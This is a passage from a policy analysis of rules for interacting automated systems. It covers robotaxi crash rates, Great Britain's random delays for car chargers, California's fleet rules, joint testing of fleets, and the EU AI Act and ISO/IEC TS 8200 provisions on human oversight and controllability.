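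Limits may also delay safety gains. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If human drivers have four such crashes per million miles, robotaxis would have about 0.7. If a cap then led people to drive ten million miles that robotaxis would otherwise have driven, it would cause about 33 extra crashes with injuries. The number would be lower if some of those passengers took the bus instead. Waymo's figure also doesn't count harm to patients when robotaxis delay ambulances.

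Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by November 19. Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless service there, so raw crash counts can't show how safe its cars are. A fair comparison of freeway safety would need crashes per mile on freeways alone. A limit is easiest to justify when it is narrow, temporary and aimed at a fault that has already recurred, as the freeway ban is.

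### Random delays for car chargers

Since June 2022, new home and workplace chargers in Great Britain have had to wait a random period of up to ten minutes before they start, unless the owner overrides the delay. Manufacturers must also make it possible to extend the maximum delay to 30 minutes remotely.

The 10,000 chargers from the earlier example would add 70 MW at once if they all started charging when the same cheap tariff began. Spreading their start times evenly over ten minutes limits the increase to 7 MW a minute, and spreading them over 30 minutes limits it to 2.3 MW a minute. If the start times are random, chance makes little difference with so many chargers. In the ten-minute case, an average of 1,000 chargers start each minute, with a standard deviation of 30, so the added load typically differs from 7 MW by about 0.2 MW. Grid operators can respond to a gradual rise like this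 much more easily than to a sudden step.

The random delay does not reduce the peak. If each car charges for three hours, all 10,000 chargers are on together after ten minutes, and the total is still 70 MW. Halving the peak would require spreading the start times over six hours. The delay also does little for a transformer on a street with 20 chargers, which still has to carry 140 kW for nearly three hours. Central management could stagger those cars, but the random delay is much harder to break because it works without sending the charger a message.

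This measure governs interactions between companies, although it applies to each charger separately. Delaying a single charger by seven minutes has no benefit by itself. Regulators chose the delay for its effect on the whole group of chargers, and it works even if the manufacturers don't coordinate.

### Rules between companies

The new Californian rules mostly lack this quality. The June 2026 version of SB 1246 defined a "fleetwide emergency" as an event that affected several vehicles with the same software, communications, navigation or operational system, which describes a common-mode failure. If two companies' cars blocked each other on a narrow street, neither company would have had to report a fleetwide emergency. The Assembly committee worried that the definition was too broad, because a fault in only a few cars could trigger a notice, and too many minor notices could overload emergency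 staff.

Joint tests would address the gap more directly. Companies could run their cars together on one track or connect their driving software to one simulator. In the earlier example of two fleets with different priority rules on a sloping street, half of the mixed encounters went wrong, so ten staged encounters would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the problem.

Rare events are harder to find this way. If a four-way tie has a probability of 3 in 100,000, testers would need about 100,000 random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, unless they already knew to stage it. Updates require repeat tests. Five companies form ten pairs, and if each company changes its software once a month, the group has to run 20 pair tests a month to keep the results current. Companies would also have to let competitors observe how their cars behave under pressure. A neutral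 laboratory could reduce that problem by publishing only whether a pair passed.

Under a more modest plan, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County intend to use a federal grant to develop shared communication protocols and emergency plans. San Francisco's supervisors have asked Waymo to take part. If other operators joined, participants could compare the operators' detours before an emergency.

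The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. People must be able to oversee such a system, override it and stop it in a safe state. The EU has deferred these duties to December 2027. They would apply to many AI traffic signal systems but largely not to robotaxis, which come under separate vehicle legislation, nor to a simple charging timer, which isn't AI. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Few other legal duties refer to interaction, but each provider has to meet this one alone and may know little about the other systems.

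ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification on controllability published in 2024, covers how people can observe an AI system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, and the cost of that transfer. It is voluntary, but a city could require it in a contract for traffic signal software. Like the AI Act, it mainly treats one system at a time, so several systems that each meet it could still jam a street together.

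| Measure | Problem it addresses | Does it govern interactions between companies? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping without remote help | Lost connections and overloaded helpers | No | Chinese standard in draft when last reported in July |
| Floor under the minimal risk condition | Stops that block others | Only indirectly | Proposal |
| Surge alerts and blackout marking | Overloaded helpers | No | In use at Waymo |
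| Emergency phone line and geofence | Cars that obstruct emergency crews | Partly, since officials can message every company | In force in California |
| Technicians and failure notices | Stranded cars and shared faults | No | Law in California, effective July 2028 |
| Limits on a fleet's size or area | Harm that grows with scale | No, the state sets them company by company | In force in California |
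| Random charger delay | Synchronised loads | Yes | In force in Great Britain |
| Joint tests | Incompatible conventions | Yes | Proposal |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Weak human oversight | Partly | Deferred to December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Difficult handovers to people | No | Published and voluntary |

Some of the missing rules could be as simple as the charger delay. Two robotaxis that have each stopped to let the other pass could be required to wait a random whole number of seconds, from one to ten, before trying again. They would choose the same number a tenth of the time, and three times in a row once in 1,000. This would require no messages between the cars, common supplier or central computer. But every fleet would have to follow the same rule. If one company programmed its cars to wait only one second, they would nearly always go first, and its competitors would soon shorten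 their own delays until the standoffs returned.
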